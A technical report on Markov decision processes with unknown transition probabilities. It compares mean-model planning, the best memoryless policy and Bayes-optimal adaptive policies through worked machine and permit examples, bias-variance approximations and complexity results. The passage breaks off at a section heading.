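# Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities: what a posterior over models adds to the choice of policy

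## Decisions when the transition probabilities are unknown

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in which each choice affects both the immediate payoff and the situation in which the next choice arises. Operations researchers developed the framework in the 1950s, and it is now used in areas such as stock control, machine maintenance, medical treatment and ecology. The standard theory assumes that the probabilities of moving from one situation to another are known. In practice people have to estimate them, often from little data, and a plan that is best for the estimates can do badly in the real system. A Bayesian treats the unknown probabilities as latent variables, meaning quantities that nobody observes directly, and holds a probability distribution over them. The question is how much using this distribution improves decisions compared with using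 a single best estimate, and how much computation this requires.

### The decision process when the probabilities are known

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a reward and a probability for every possible next state. The Markov assumption is that, given the current state and action, these probabilities do not depend on what happened earlier. Rewards add up over either a fixed number of periods, called the horizon, or an infinite future. In the infinite case, a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward t periods ahead by γ^t.

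A firm inspects a machine once a year and finds it good, worn or failed. A good machine runs and earns 20. A year later it is still good with probability 0.5, worn with probability 0.4 and failed with probability 0.1. The firm can run a worn machine for another year, which earns 12 and carries a probability q of failure (otherwise the machine stays worn), or pay 10 for a repair that takes the year and leaves the machine good. A failed machine needs replacing, which costs 35 and also takes a year. The discount factor γ is 0.8. *Robust Remanufacturing Planning with Parameter Uncertainty* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) studies a fuller version of this problem, in which the operator can continue, remanufacture or scrap a part, and each remanufacture leaves the part less resistant to wear.

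A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value in a state is the expected total discounted reward from that state on. The Bellman equation ties these values together: the value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state. If the firm always repairs a worn machine, the equations are

V(good) = 20 + 0.8 × [0.5 V(good) + 0.4 V(worn) + 0.1 V(failed)]

V(worn) = −10 + 0.8 V(good)

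V(failed) = −35 + 0.8 V(good)

and their solution is 50, 30 and 5. To see whether repair is the right choice, compare it with running the worn machine for one year and repairing from then on. That is worth 12 + 0.8 × [(1 − q) × 30 + q × 5], or 36 − 20q, which exceeds 30 exactly when q is below 0.3. So the firm should run a worn machine if q is below 0.3 and repair it if q is above.

The general version of this comparison puts a maximum over actions into the equation:

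V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where r(s, a) is the reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the central theorem for finite, discounted problems. The equation has exactly one solution, and taking a maximising action in each state yields a policy that is optimal from every starting point. The proof rests on a shrinking property. Put two different guesses for V into the right-hand side, and the largest gap between the results is at most γ times the largest gap between the guesses, so repeated substitution closes in on a single answer.

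The theorem also covers policies that use the whole history of states and actions. None of them does better than the best memoryless policy, which chooses each action using only the current state (and, with a finite horizon, the time). This greatly simplifies the choice of policy, but it depends on knowing the transition probabilities.

### Two ways to describe what the firm does not know

A model here is one complete set of transition probabilities, and we assume that exactly one model is true. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over models, multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability of the observed transitions under that model, and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The resulting distribution is the posterior.

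One common choice of prior is a separate Dirichlet distribution for each pair of state and action. A Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter for each possible next state, and its density is proportional to the product of the probabilities, each raised to the power of its parameter minus 1. This prior is convenient because the posterior is also a Dirichlet distribution, obtained by adding the observed count of each next state to its parameter (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*).

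Suppose the firm does not know how a year of running affects a good machine. It starts from a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) prior, under which all combinations of the probabilities of ending the year good, worn or failed are equally likely. It then observes 11 machine-years that begin in good condition, of which 4 end good, 6 worn and 1 failed, so the posterior is Dirichlet(5, 7, 2). The mean of each probability is its parameter divided by the total of 14, which gives 5/14 for good, 7/14 for worn and 2/14 for failed. Averaging every transition probability in this way gives the mean model, a single model that stands in for the whole posterior.

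The mean does not show how uncertain the estimate is. For a Dirichlet distribution with total N, a probability with mean m has variance m(1 − m)/(N + 1), so the failure probability here has a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of about 0.09. A true rate of 5 per cent or 25 per cent would be plausible. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would cut the standard deviation to about 0.03.

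Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, which calls the Dirichlet by its older name, "multidimensional Beta", points out that once its k parameters match the expected values of k probabilities, only one number is left to express how sure the analyst is about all of them. An analyst who is confident about one outcome and unsure about another therefore cannot fully express this. Silver's remedy was a least-squares compromise. For four outcomes with expected probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and a separate variance for each, it gives parameters of 5, 9, 14 and 19, as if the analyst's prior opinion were worth 47 observations. Using a separate distribution for each state-action pair also means that evidence about good machines does not change the estimates for worn ones. This is convenient, but a workshop that is hard on good machines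 is probably hard on worn ones too.

The alternative is a finite list of models with a weight on each, which suits cases where sources disagree. Steimle (2019), in *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity*, starts from the problem of planning treatment when two well-established calculators of cardiovascular risk give conflicting estimates for the same patient. In the machine example, suppose the manufacturer's figures imply a q of 0.1 (the sturdy model), a workshop's records imply a q of 0.5 (the fragile model), and the firm weights the two equally. If the firm runs a worn machine for a year and it fails, the sturdy and fragile models' new weights are in the ratio 0.1 to 0.5, so the fragile model has probability 5/6. If the machine survives, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.5, and the sturdy model's probability rises to about 0.64.

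Silver's own example of a finite list contains an arithmetic error, though the update rule is sound. Two identical-looking mice move between two cages with different, known transition probabilities. An observer who initially gives mouse 1 a probability of 0.8 sees one of them make six moves. Those moves have probability 0.003969 under mouse 1 and 0.01 under mouse 2, so the posterior for mouse 1 is 0.61. Silver misplaced a decimal point, printed 0.137, and concluded that the six observations had reversed the observer's best guess. With Silver's penalties of 5 for wrongly naming mouse 1 and 16 for wrongly naming mouse 2, the corrected expected penalties are about 1.9 and 9.8, so the observer should still name mouse 1.

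Silver found distributions placed directly on the probabilities more appealing, but finite lists of models much easier to compute with. A list can also represent dependence between states, since one model can use pessimistic probabilities in every state. However, the true model may not be on the list. A longer list reduces this problem but takes more computation. *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty* (Lee, Hou and colleagues, 2018) turns continuous unknowns into a list by dividing the range of each parameter into K bins. With d parameters, this produces K^d models, so three parameters with ten bins each produce a thousand.

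### Chance within a model and doubt about the model

Data reduce uncertainty about the model, such as doubt about the value of q, but they do not remove chance within a model. Even a firm that knows q exactly cannot tell whether its machine will fail this year. Steimle calls this chance "uncertainty" and doubt about the model "ambiguity", while Zhu and colleagues write of internal and external uncertainty.

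Over a single year, the distinction doesn't change the probability of failure. With equal weights on 0.1 and 0.5, a worn machine fails next year with probability 0.3, just like a machine whose q is exactly 0.3. Over two years of running, however, a machine with a q of 0.3 survives with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while under the two weighted models the probability is the average of 0.81 and 0.25, which is 0.53. It is higher because surviving the first year makes a q of 0.1 more likely. Each outcome is therefore evidence about the next, and a policy can gain from taking past outcomes into account.

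### Three decision problems

That possibility splits the original problem into three, and the machine example is enough to distinguish them. Suppose the machine starts out worn. The table gives the value of three policies in each model.

| Policy for a worn machine | Sturdy (q = 0.1) | Fragile (q = 0.5) | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 46.5 | 20.2 | 33.4 |
| Always repair | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
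| Run until it fails, then always repair | 44.3 | 23.3 | 33.8 |

**The best policy that learns while acting.** The last column gives the posterior mean value, which is a policy's expected total reward in each model, averaged over the posterior. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest posterior mean value of all policies, including those that use past observations. The third row shows how memory can help. After a failure, the firm has good reason to think its machine is fragile, and switching to repair raises the average to 33.8, above that of either fixed rule. The gain is small in this example, but the Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well as this simple rule. It can choose each action from the belief state alone, which is the current state together with the current posterior. Treating belief states as the states of a larger MDP gives the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which has known transition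 probabilities and its own Bellman equation.

**The best memoryless policy for the posterior.** The firm must commit to one action for each state. Always running is the best such policy, scoring 33.4 against 30. When the posterior is a finite list of weighted models, this problem is the multi-model MDP (Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, 2021). *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) makes explicit that the weights keep their initial values whatever happens along the way. There are practical reasons to give up the chance to learn. Grand-Clément notes that policies which depend on the history can be hard to store and deploy, and Steimle prefers the memoryless problem for medicine because its solutions are simple enough to put into practice.

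A robust policy performs acceptably across models under some stated criterion, and the choice of criterion can change which policy is best. A firm that could not survive the bad case may care more about the value under the worst model than about the average. By that criterion, always repairing is better than always running, because it yields 30 in both models, whereas running yields only 20.2 if the machine is fragile. Another criterion is largest regret, where regret is the value a policy loses in a given model compared with the policy that is optimal for that model. Always running is then better, with a largest regret of 9.8 against 16.5 for always repairing. Lee and colleagues object that policies built for the worst case can be too conservative when that case is extreme, and do poorly when gathering information is valuable. Both objections have some force here. A firm that always repairs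 never runs a worn machine, so it never learns whether the machine is fragile.

### Where the three problems came from

Control engineers had already studied learning while acting. A. A. Feldbaum's 1961 work on "dual control" dealt with controlling a system while learning its unknown parameters. Zhu and colleagues credit Silver, whose report grew out of a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with introducing the Bayesian approach to MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities. Much of the report concerns the narrower question of how much to pay for observations before making a decision. In one version of the mouse problem, an observer can name a mouse at once, at an expected cost of 3.5, or pay to watch up to three moves first, which lowers the expected cost to about 3. Silver left open the problem of choosing a whole policy when the transition matrix is uncertain,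 remarking that the analysis "appears to be quite formidable".

Ten years later Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, studied both the robust and the Bayesian problems. For the robust problem, they adapted policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, to find the best policies under the least and the most favourable probabilities. They then used the values of those policies as bounds in an enumeration algorithm for the Bayesian problem. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, returned to the agent that learns as it acts. Duff's "hyperstates" are the belief states described above. Their number grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so Duff used simulation and approximation.

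### What each kind of evidence can establish

Claims about these problems rest on proofs, simulations and field records, which warrant different kinds of trust. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases that may never come up in practice, but it guarantees nothing once an assumption fails. For example, a theorem establishes that memoryless policies suffice for every finite discounted MDP with known probabilities, but the third row of the table shows that they no longer suffice when q is unknown.

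In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true model, runs competing policies in it many times and measures how much each one loses. The results may not hold for problems that weren't tested. If the researcher draws the true models from the same prior that the Bayesian policy uses, that policy gets an advantage it may not have outside the simulation.

A field record, by contrast, comes from a real system, with all the features that a modeller would have left out. But it covers only one system with one history, usually without a control, so a manager who adopts a new policy never sees what the old one would have done in the same years.

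## When the full posterior changes the best policy, and when its mean is enough

The least computationally demanding way to use a posterior is to average it. The firm computes the mean model, solves it and follows the resulting policy. In one class of problems that policy is Bayes-optimal, so the rest of the posterior adds nothing. Outside that class, the mean model can misestimate a policy's value by enough to reverse a decision, and planning in it gives no value to learning. Both failures occur because the posterior changes as observations arrive, and a plan made in the mean model ignores those changes.

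### The Bellman equation for belief states

Suppose the process is in state s, the posterior puts weight b(m) on each model m, and the decision-maker takes action a. The probability of moving to state s′ is the average over the models:

p̄_b(s′ | s, a) = Σ b(m) p_m(s′ | s, a)

Once s′ has occurred, Bayes' rule gives each model a new weight:

b′(m) = b(m) p_m(s′ | s, a) / p̄_b(s′ | s, a)

The current belief state (s, b), the action and the next state together determine the next belief state (s′, b′). The probabilities of these moves contain nothing unknown, so the belief states form an MDP of their own, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its Bellman equation is

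V(s, b) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p̄_b(s′ | s, a) V(s′, b′) ]

where the sum runs over next states and b′ depends on both a and s′. There are infinitely many possible belief states, but with bounded rewards and γ below 1 the shrinking argument for ordinary MDPs still gives a single solution.

With Dirichlet posteriors, as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues show, both calculations need only the running counts of observed transitions.

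In this equation, an informative action is valuable because later choices can depend on b′ and so earn better rewards. The equation contains no separate bonus for gathering information. Solving it exactly is generally intractable.

### Planning on a frozen posterior

If we replace b′ with b on the right-hand side, the posterior stays the same however the process moves. It then drops out of the state, leaving an ordinary Bellman equation with the mean model's transition probabilities, p̄_b. Planning with a fixed posterior is therefore the same calculation as planning in the mean model, so two posteriors with the same mean give the same plan even if one is far wider.

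Freezing would be correct if each step used a new model drawn independently from the posterior. This is roughly the situation when a crop's survival depends on weather that varies independently from year to year. Last year's result doesn't change this year's chances, so a planner needs only the mean. Here, though, one model is true throughout, so every transition is evidence about the next.

Current research still mixes the two cases. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy from a fixed dataset, using a set of learned models and a posterior over them. Its main objective draws a new model at every simulated step. As long as the posterior stays fixed, drawing a model and then drawing a next state from it gives exactly the mean model's probabilities. One of the paper's propositions implies this, since it shows that the sampled learning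 target equals the averaged target plus noise. Between posterior updates, the algorithm therefore solves the mean model, apart from a penalty for straying too far from a reference policy, although Lin and colleagues present it as an alternative to relying on a point estimate. They note that the objective becomes the posterior mean value if the algorithm instead draws one model per episode and keeps it. They call a policy "Bayes-optimal" if it has the highest posterior mean value, but their policies depend only on the current state, so in this report's terms it is the best memoryless policy.

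### When the mean is enough

A row of the transition table is the list of next-state probabilities for one state-action pair. If the rows are independent under the posterior and no run of the process can use the same row twice, the mean model's optimal policy is Bayes-optimal.

To prove this, take any policy, with or without memory, and any history of states and actions up to the present. The probability of that history under a given model is the product of the policy's action probabilities and one transition probability from each row used so far. The action probabilities are the same under every model, so they cancel out of Bayes' rule. Because the rows are independent, the history changes the posterior only for the rows already used. The next row is not among them, so the firm's distribution over it is the one it started with, and each next state has exactly its probability in the mean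 model.

This is true at every step, so multiplying the step probabilities together gives every history the same probability under the posterior as in the mean model. Every policy's posterior mean value therefore equals its value in the mean model, and the best policy in the mean model is the best policy overall. It is also memoryless, because the mean model is an ordinary MDP.

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, state that the two values are equal for a fixed memoryless policy, assuming independent rows and no revisited states. Bayes-optimality needs the stronger version above because the competing policies include ones that depend on history. The conditions can be loosened slightly to let a row recur freely if the firm already knows its probabilities, since no observation can change the firm's beliefs about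 it.

Some real problems nearly meet these conditions. For example, a project might pass through a series of stages with largely unrelated success rates and never return to an earlier stage. Most MDPs do not meet the conditions because states can recur, as when a machine stays worn or a patient stays healthy for several periods in a row.

Luis and colleagues call the ban on revisited states non-restrictive for problems with a finite horizon, since adding time to the state makes "worn in year 1" and "worn in year 2" different states. This removes the loop, but both states still depend on the same unknown failure probability, so their transition rows are not independent. This is why the worn machine in the previous section survived two years of running with probability 0.53, rather than the mean model's 0.49. Adding time to the state makes the result apply only if the transition probabilities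 vary independently between periods.

### What a loop does

This example shows how much a loop can matter. A machine earns 1 in each period it runs, then survives to the next period with probability p, which is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. The discount factor is 0.9. A failed machine is worthless, and the firm can sell a working one at any time for 4.

The value v of running the machine until it fails satisfies v = 1 + 0.9pv, so v = 1/(1 − 0.9p). This is 1.82 if p is 0.5 and 10 if p is 1. The posterior mean value of running is therefore 5.91, and the firm should run the machine. In the mean model, p is 0.75 and running is worth only 3.08, so the optimal policy is to sell. If the firm follows that policy, it gives up 1.91 by relying on a survival rate it knows is wrong, since p is either 0.5 or 1.

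The belief-state equation shows where the difference arises. In both calculations, the machine survives its first period with probability 0.75. If it survives, the probability that p = 1 rises to 2/3, so running it from then on is worth 7.27. Running it from the start is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.75 × 7.27 = 5.91. The probability that p = 1 rises to 4/5 after two survivals and 8/9 after three, but the mean model keeps using 0.75 however long the machine has lasted.

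The mean model can understate or overstate the expected value of a policy. It understates the value 1/(1 − 0.9p), which curves upwards as p rises, so that the average of the values is higher than the value at the average. It overstates values that curve downwards. Suppose the firm is waiting for a single payment of 1, which arrives in each period, starting with the next one, with a fixed probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, again with equal odds. Waiting is worth 0.47 in one model and 0.89 in the other, an average of 0.68, but the mean model gives 0.82. If the firm's only other choice were to take 0.75 now, using the mean model would lead it to wait when it should take the money.

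### What correlated rows do

Correlation between rows can cause the same problem without a loop. A firm needs permits from two offices, one after the other, and earns 1 if it gets both. It thinks each office approves applications with probability 0.1 or 0.9, and considers the two equally likely. In the mean model each office approves half of all applications, so the chance of getting both permits is 0.25.

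That is correct if the offices are independent. If both follow the same unknown guidelines, they are either both strict or both lenient, and the chance of two approvals is the average of 0.01 and 0.81, or 0.41. If one office is lenient exactly when the other is strict, the chance is only 0.09. All three cases have the same mean model. Suppose the firm could take a sure 0.3 instead of applying. It should apply if the offices share guidelines and take the 0.3 otherwise, but the best policy in the mean model is to take the 0.3 in all three cases.

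This drawback comes from giving every state-action pair its own Dirichlet distribution, which assumes the rows are independent whether or not they really are.

### What learning adds

In the next example, unlike the earlier ones, the best policy depends on what the firm observes along the way. There are two rounds, with no discounting. In each round the firm chooses between a known option that pays 0.5 and an unknown one that pays 1 with some probability and otherwise nothing. That probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.8, and is the same in both rounds. The state is only the round number, so a memoryless policy cannot react to the result of the first round.

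The unknown option yields an average reward of 0.45, less than the known option's 0.5, so the best memoryless plan takes the known option twice, for a total of 1.00.

Now let the firm try the unknown option first. It pays out with probability 0.45. After a payout the probability of the better model rises to 8/9 and the option's expected payment to 0.72, so the firm should choose it again. If there is no payout, the probability of the better model drops to 2/11 and the expected payment to 0.23, and the firm should switch to the known option. In total this is worth

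0.45 + 0.45 × 0.72 + 0.55 × 0.50 = 1.05

and it is the Bayes-optimal policy. The firm accepts 0.05 less in the first round to gain 0.10 in the second.

A firm that knew the model from the start would do better still. It would take the known option twice and earn 1.00 if the probability is 0.1, or take the unknown option twice and earn 1.60 if it is 0.8. The average is 1.30.

### Three gaps in value

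These examples point to three gains, all measured in posterior mean value. The gain from using the full posterior instead of its mean is the value of the best memoryless policy minus that of the mean model's optimal policy. The gain from adapting is the value of the Bayes-optimal policy minus that of the best memoryless policy. The gain from knowing the true model is the further increase from learning it before starting and following its optimal policy. The first two gains can't be negative because a wider choice of policies never lowers the best value, and the third can't be because no policy does better in a model than that model's own optimal policy.

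| Posterior mean value | Machine that can be sold | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean model's optimal policy | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Best memoryless policy | 5.91 | 1.00 |
| Bayes-optimal policy | 5.91 | 1.05 |
| Optimal policy for each model, with the model known | 7.00 | 1.30 |

In the machine problem, planning with the full posterior gains 1.91 over planning with its mean, and adapting gains nothing. The firm learns only by running the machine. The machine's survival makes the firm more confident in a decision it has already made, and a failure comes too late to be useful. In the two-round problem, adapting gains 0.05, but a firm that cannot adapt gains nothing by using the full posterior instead of its mean. So in principle a problem can have either gap without the other, and a large total uncertainty doesn't show which one matters.

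Knowing the truth is worth 1.09 in the machine problem and 0.25 in the two-round problem. No policy can gain these amounts, because they depend on information that the firm does not have when it starts. They are useful mainly as an upper limit on what a firm that would otherwise follow the Bayes-optimal policy should pay for a study done before it starts.

Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*, uses the same quantities to bound the Bayes-optimal value when it can't be computed. Any policy's posterior mean value is a lower bound, and the average of the models' optimal values is an upper bound. Dimitrakakis finds a memoryless policy by working backwards from the last period and choosing, in each state, the action with the highest value averaged over the models. In an illustration with eight models, this policy gave a much tighter lower bound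 than the mean model's policy when the weights were spread out. The two bounds coincided once most of the weight was on one model.

The backward calculation uses the starting weights at every step, so it may not find the best memoryless policy. The state at a given time is evidence about the model, even without the earlier history. For example, a machine still running in year 10 is probably sturdy.

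Dimitrakakis also bounds the value of adapting when there is little left to learn. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and no future observation can change the weights by more than ε in total (the sum of the absolute changes), then the backward calculation gives a policy whose value is within εR/(1 − γ)² of the Bayes-optimal value. But the bound is loose. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1 it equals 100ε, while no policy can earn more than 10, so it is informative only for ε below 0.1. In the machine problem, adapting is worth nothing even though a single failure would move the weights by a total of 1.

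### How large the mean model's error is

The firm can estimate a policy's posterior mean value by sampling many models and averaging the policy's value across them. *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) also gives an approximate formula for a fixed memoryless policy, which helps explain when the mean model's error is large. If P is the unknown matrix of transition probabilities under that policy and R is the vector of rewards, the policy's values are V = (I − γP)⁻¹R. An error in R changes V linearly, but the matrix inversion can turn a small error in P into a large error in V, especially when γ is close to 1.

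Let P̂ be the posterior mean of P, and let D = P − P̂ be the error, which averages zero over the posterior. Also let X = (I − γP̂)⁻¹, so that V̂ = XR is the policy's value in the mean model. The true value is then a series in D:

V = V̂ + γXDV̂ + γ²XDXDV̂ + …

Averaging over the posterior removes the term with a single D. If the rows are independent, the rewards depend only on the state and action and are known, and the policy picks one action in each state, the formulas of Mannor and colleagues reduce to

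mean of V ≈ V̂ + γ²XQV̂, where Q_ij = Σ_k cov(P_ik, P_ij) X_ki

covariance of V ≈ γ²XWXᵀ, where W_ii = Σ_j Σ_k V̂_j V̂_k cov(P_ij, P_ik)

and W is zero off the diagonal. The second part of the first formula, γ²XQV̂, is the bias, meaning the amount by which the posterior mean value exceeds the value in the mean model. For a Dirichlet distribution with total N, the variances are those given in the previous section, and two probabilities with means m_j and m_k have covariance −m_j m_k/(N + 1). Readers who look up the bias formula in the survey by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues should note a slip. The leftover terms there begin at second order, when with known rewards they begin at third.

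The entry X_ki is the expected discounted number of visits to state i by a process that starts in state k. So Q_ij can differ from zero only if the process can return to i after using i's row. Without loops the bias disappears, as proved above. The formula does not cover correlated rows, which would add covariances between rows. In the permit example, these covariances account for the whole error.

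In the machine problem, p has a variance of 0.0625. The approximate formulas give running the machine a mean value of 4.55 and a standard deviation of 2.13, compared with exact values of 5.91 and 4.09. The correction is large enough to reverse the decision to sell, but the two models are so far apart that it covers only about half the gap between the mean value and the value under the mean model. *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) justifies stopping at second order when the error in P is smaller than (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.11 for γ = 0.9. For the machine, this error is 0.5 if measured as the largest sum of absolute differences in any row, which is well above the limit.

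Suppose the firm had more data, so that its posterior for p was a Dirichlet with parameters totaling 99, still with a mean of 0.75. The value of running would then have a bias of about 0.04 and a standard deviation of about 0.37, compared with a value of 3.08 in the mean model. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. The noise is therefore typically much larger than the bias, so Mannor and colleagues conclude that correcting the bias is not useful.

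That is reasonable advice for someone forecasting what a policy will earn. It is less convincing for someone choosing between policies by their posterior mean value, because only the bias, not the spread, can change that ranking. If policy A is at least as good as policy B in the mean model, B's posterior mean value can exceed A's by at most the difference between their biases. Selling the machine has no bias, so with a total of 99 the firm would lose at most about 0.04 by trusting the mean model. The advantage of using the full posterior instead of its mean therefore soon becomes negligible for rows the firm observes often, provided the rows really are independent. But a rarely tried action keeps a wide posterior however much data the firm has about everything else.

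The spread can remain large even with a lot of data. Mannor and colleagues used records from a mail-order firm that decides whether to send the next catalogue to each of 1.72 million customers. They described customers by how recently and how often they had bought and how much they had spent, which gave 64 states. They then split the customers into segments and estimated the value of the firm's existing mailing policy separately from each one. With 0.66 million transactions per segment, the estimates had a standard deviation of $0.35 around a value of $5.88, or about 6 per cent. With 16.26 million, the standard deviation was still $0.16. If customers had followed the Markov model exactly, 25 times as much data should have cut it about fivefold, but it fell by little more than half. Part of the reason may be that there were few segments of the larger size to compare. The researchers' variance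 formula also fitted the catalogue data less well than simulated data, which they attributed to customers not behaving like a real Markov process.

When the rows are independent and no state recurs, an approximation is unnecessary. The bias is zero, and Luis and colleagues prove that the variance U of a policy's value obeys a Bellman equation of its own:

U(s) = γ²u(s) + γ² Σ p̄(s′ | s) U(s′)

Here p̄(s′ | s) is the mean model's probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy. The term u(s) is the variance of the next state's average value in the mean model, minus the part that would remain on average if the firm knew the true model. Earlier work had only an upper bound. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) compares the exact variance with that bound in a small example with four equally likely models. At the starting state, the exact variance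 is 15.7 and the bound is 21.3. The difference matters to anyone who uses the variance to decide how cautious to be.

### How much a policy without memory can lose

Adapting was worth only 0.05 over two rounds, but its value can grow with the horizon. Suppose the firm chooses between the known and the unknown option in each of T rounds. Under a memoryless policy, the unknown option still yields only 0.45 a round in expectation, so the policy earns at most 0.5T. With memory, the firm can instead try the unknown option for ten rounds, keep it if it has paid out at least five times, and otherwise switch to the known option for good. In either model, this rule settles on the worse option with a probability below 1 per cent, so from the eleventh round it earns about 0.65 a round on average. Over 100 rounds it earns about 63, against 50 for the best memoryless policy, and each further round adds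 about 0.15 to the difference.

*Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* includes a theorem that in some multi-model MDPs, every memoryless policy has regret that grows in proportion to the horizon. Regret here is the shortfall in posterior mean value against the best policy with memory, so it measures the value of adapting. It differs from regret against each model's own optimal policy. The inequality printed with the theorem would mean that regret eventually exceeds every multiple of the horizon, which is impossible when rewards are bounded. The theorem as worded is correct, and the T-round example proves it.

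The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not how common they are. In the machine problem, adapting adds nothing over any horizon. Discounting also limits the loss from not adapting. In the T-round problem, a policy that knows the model earns an average of 0.65 a round, and no learner can beat that, so adapting can add at most 0.15 a round. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can add at most 1.5 in total, however long the process runs.

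## Proofs that the exact optimum is intractable

The Bayes-adaptive MDP turns learning while acting into ordinary planning, but over an enormous number of belief states. Computers can solve small cases exactly, but no algorithm can quickly find the Bayes-optimal policy for every problem unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Finding the best memoryless policy is also hard, although easier in theory.

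### How fast belief states multiply

Transition counts determine the posterior for a finite list of models, just as they do for Dirichlet rows. A process with 2 states and 2 actions has 8 possible transitions, so 8 counters record everything the decision-maker has learned. After 20 steps the counters add up to 20, which can happen in 888,030 ways. Only 128,094 of these can occur from a known starting state, because the process cannot leave a state twice without returning in between.

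A third state raises the number of counters to 18 and the upper limit after 20 steps to about 16 billion. S states and A actions need S²A counters, and for fixed S and A the number of combinations grows as a power of the horizon. The exponential growth described earlier arises when a planner keeps every history separate. The two-state example has 4²⁰ histories, or about a trillion, but many contain the same transitions in a different order and so lead to the same posterior. A planner that merges these histories can solve a two-state problem exactly over a fairly long horizon. Ten states and two actions need 200 counters, which is too many for merging to make an exact solution practical.

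These numbers describe the work done by one method, which visits every belief state. A better method might skip most of them.

### Satia and Lave's enumeration

Satia and Lave's implicit enumeration algorithm is a method of this kind. Its upper bound is the max-max value, from the most favourable transition probabilities, and its lower bound is the max-min value, from the least favourable ones. The Bayes-optimal value lies between the two, because a guarantee that holds in every model also holds on average, and no policy has a value above the max-max value in any model. If one action's upper bound is below another's lower bound, the search can drop the first action without following its consequences further.

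Take the machine from the previous section that earns 1 in each period and survives with probability 0.5 or 1. The firm can sell it for 4, and running it in the better model earns 10, so a working machine is worth between 4 and 10. A search that looks one period ahead finds that running is worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 0.75 × 4 = 3.70 and at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 = 7.75. The value of selling, 4, lies between these bounds, so the search has to continue. If it updates the posterior after each survival and uses the lower bound of 4 only after the fifth, it finds that running is worth at least 4.16. It can then discard selling, although it has not yet found the exact value of running, 5.91.

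The bounds take little computation when the set of models lets each row of the transition table vary independently. Grand-Clément shows that this condition, called rectangularity, makes worst-case planning efficient. If the models link the rows, a planner can still get valid bounds by using a larger set in which the rows vary independently, but these bounds are looser and may eliminate few actions. The amount of work implicit enumeration saves therefore depends on the problem, and can range from a great deal to almost none.

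### The model as a hidden state

To prove that every method is slow on some problems, researchers treat the model as part of the state. This makes the problem a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a decision process in which the decision-maker sees only signals that depend on the state. The full state consists of the ordinary state, which the decision-maker sees, and the true model, which stays hidden and never changes. The posterior is the decision-maker's probability distribution over the possible models.

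A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and that PSPACE-complete problems are harder still.

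General POMDPs are PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon and undecidable over an infinite one, where no algorithm answers every case correctly. But a hidden model is a special kind of hidden state, so problems where only the model is hidden can be easier. For example, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, ask whether some policy achieves a long-run goal with probability 1 in every model on a finite list. For a broad class of goals, this question is PSPACE-complete, whereas for general POMDPs it is undecidable.

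The hidden-model problem therefore needs its own hardness proof. Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012), in *MOMDPs*, give one for finite horizons. They show that deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, so hidden models are in this sense as hard as general POMDPs over a finite horizon.

Chadès and colleagues start their proof from a puzzle already known to be PSPACE-hard. One of several equally likely worlds is true. A player may ask a limited number of questions, and each answer is drawn at random from those consistent with the true world. The player earns a reward for identifying the world with certainty. To turn this into a hidden-model problem, they make each world a model, each question an action and each answer an observed state, and the player names a world with a final action.

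The payoffs printed in the proof need a small correction. The penalty for a wrong final answer is only as large as the largest possible reward, so naming a likely world can be worthwhile even without certainty. An unsure player also cannot decline to answer without a penalty, whereas in the original puzzle a player who does not identify the world receives 0. The two problems match if the player can decline for a payoff of 0 and the penalty for a wrong answer is so large that naming a world is worthwhile only with certainty.

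Over a finite horizon, deciding whether a memoryless policy can achieve a given average value across a list of models is in NP. Such a policy is a table with one action for each state and period, and a computer can quickly calculate its value in each model to check the average. A policy with memory may need separate instructions for exponentially many histories, which is too many to write down. Restricting the choice to memoryless policies therefore makes the problem easier in theory, unless NP equals PSPACE.

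### A logical formula written as a list of models

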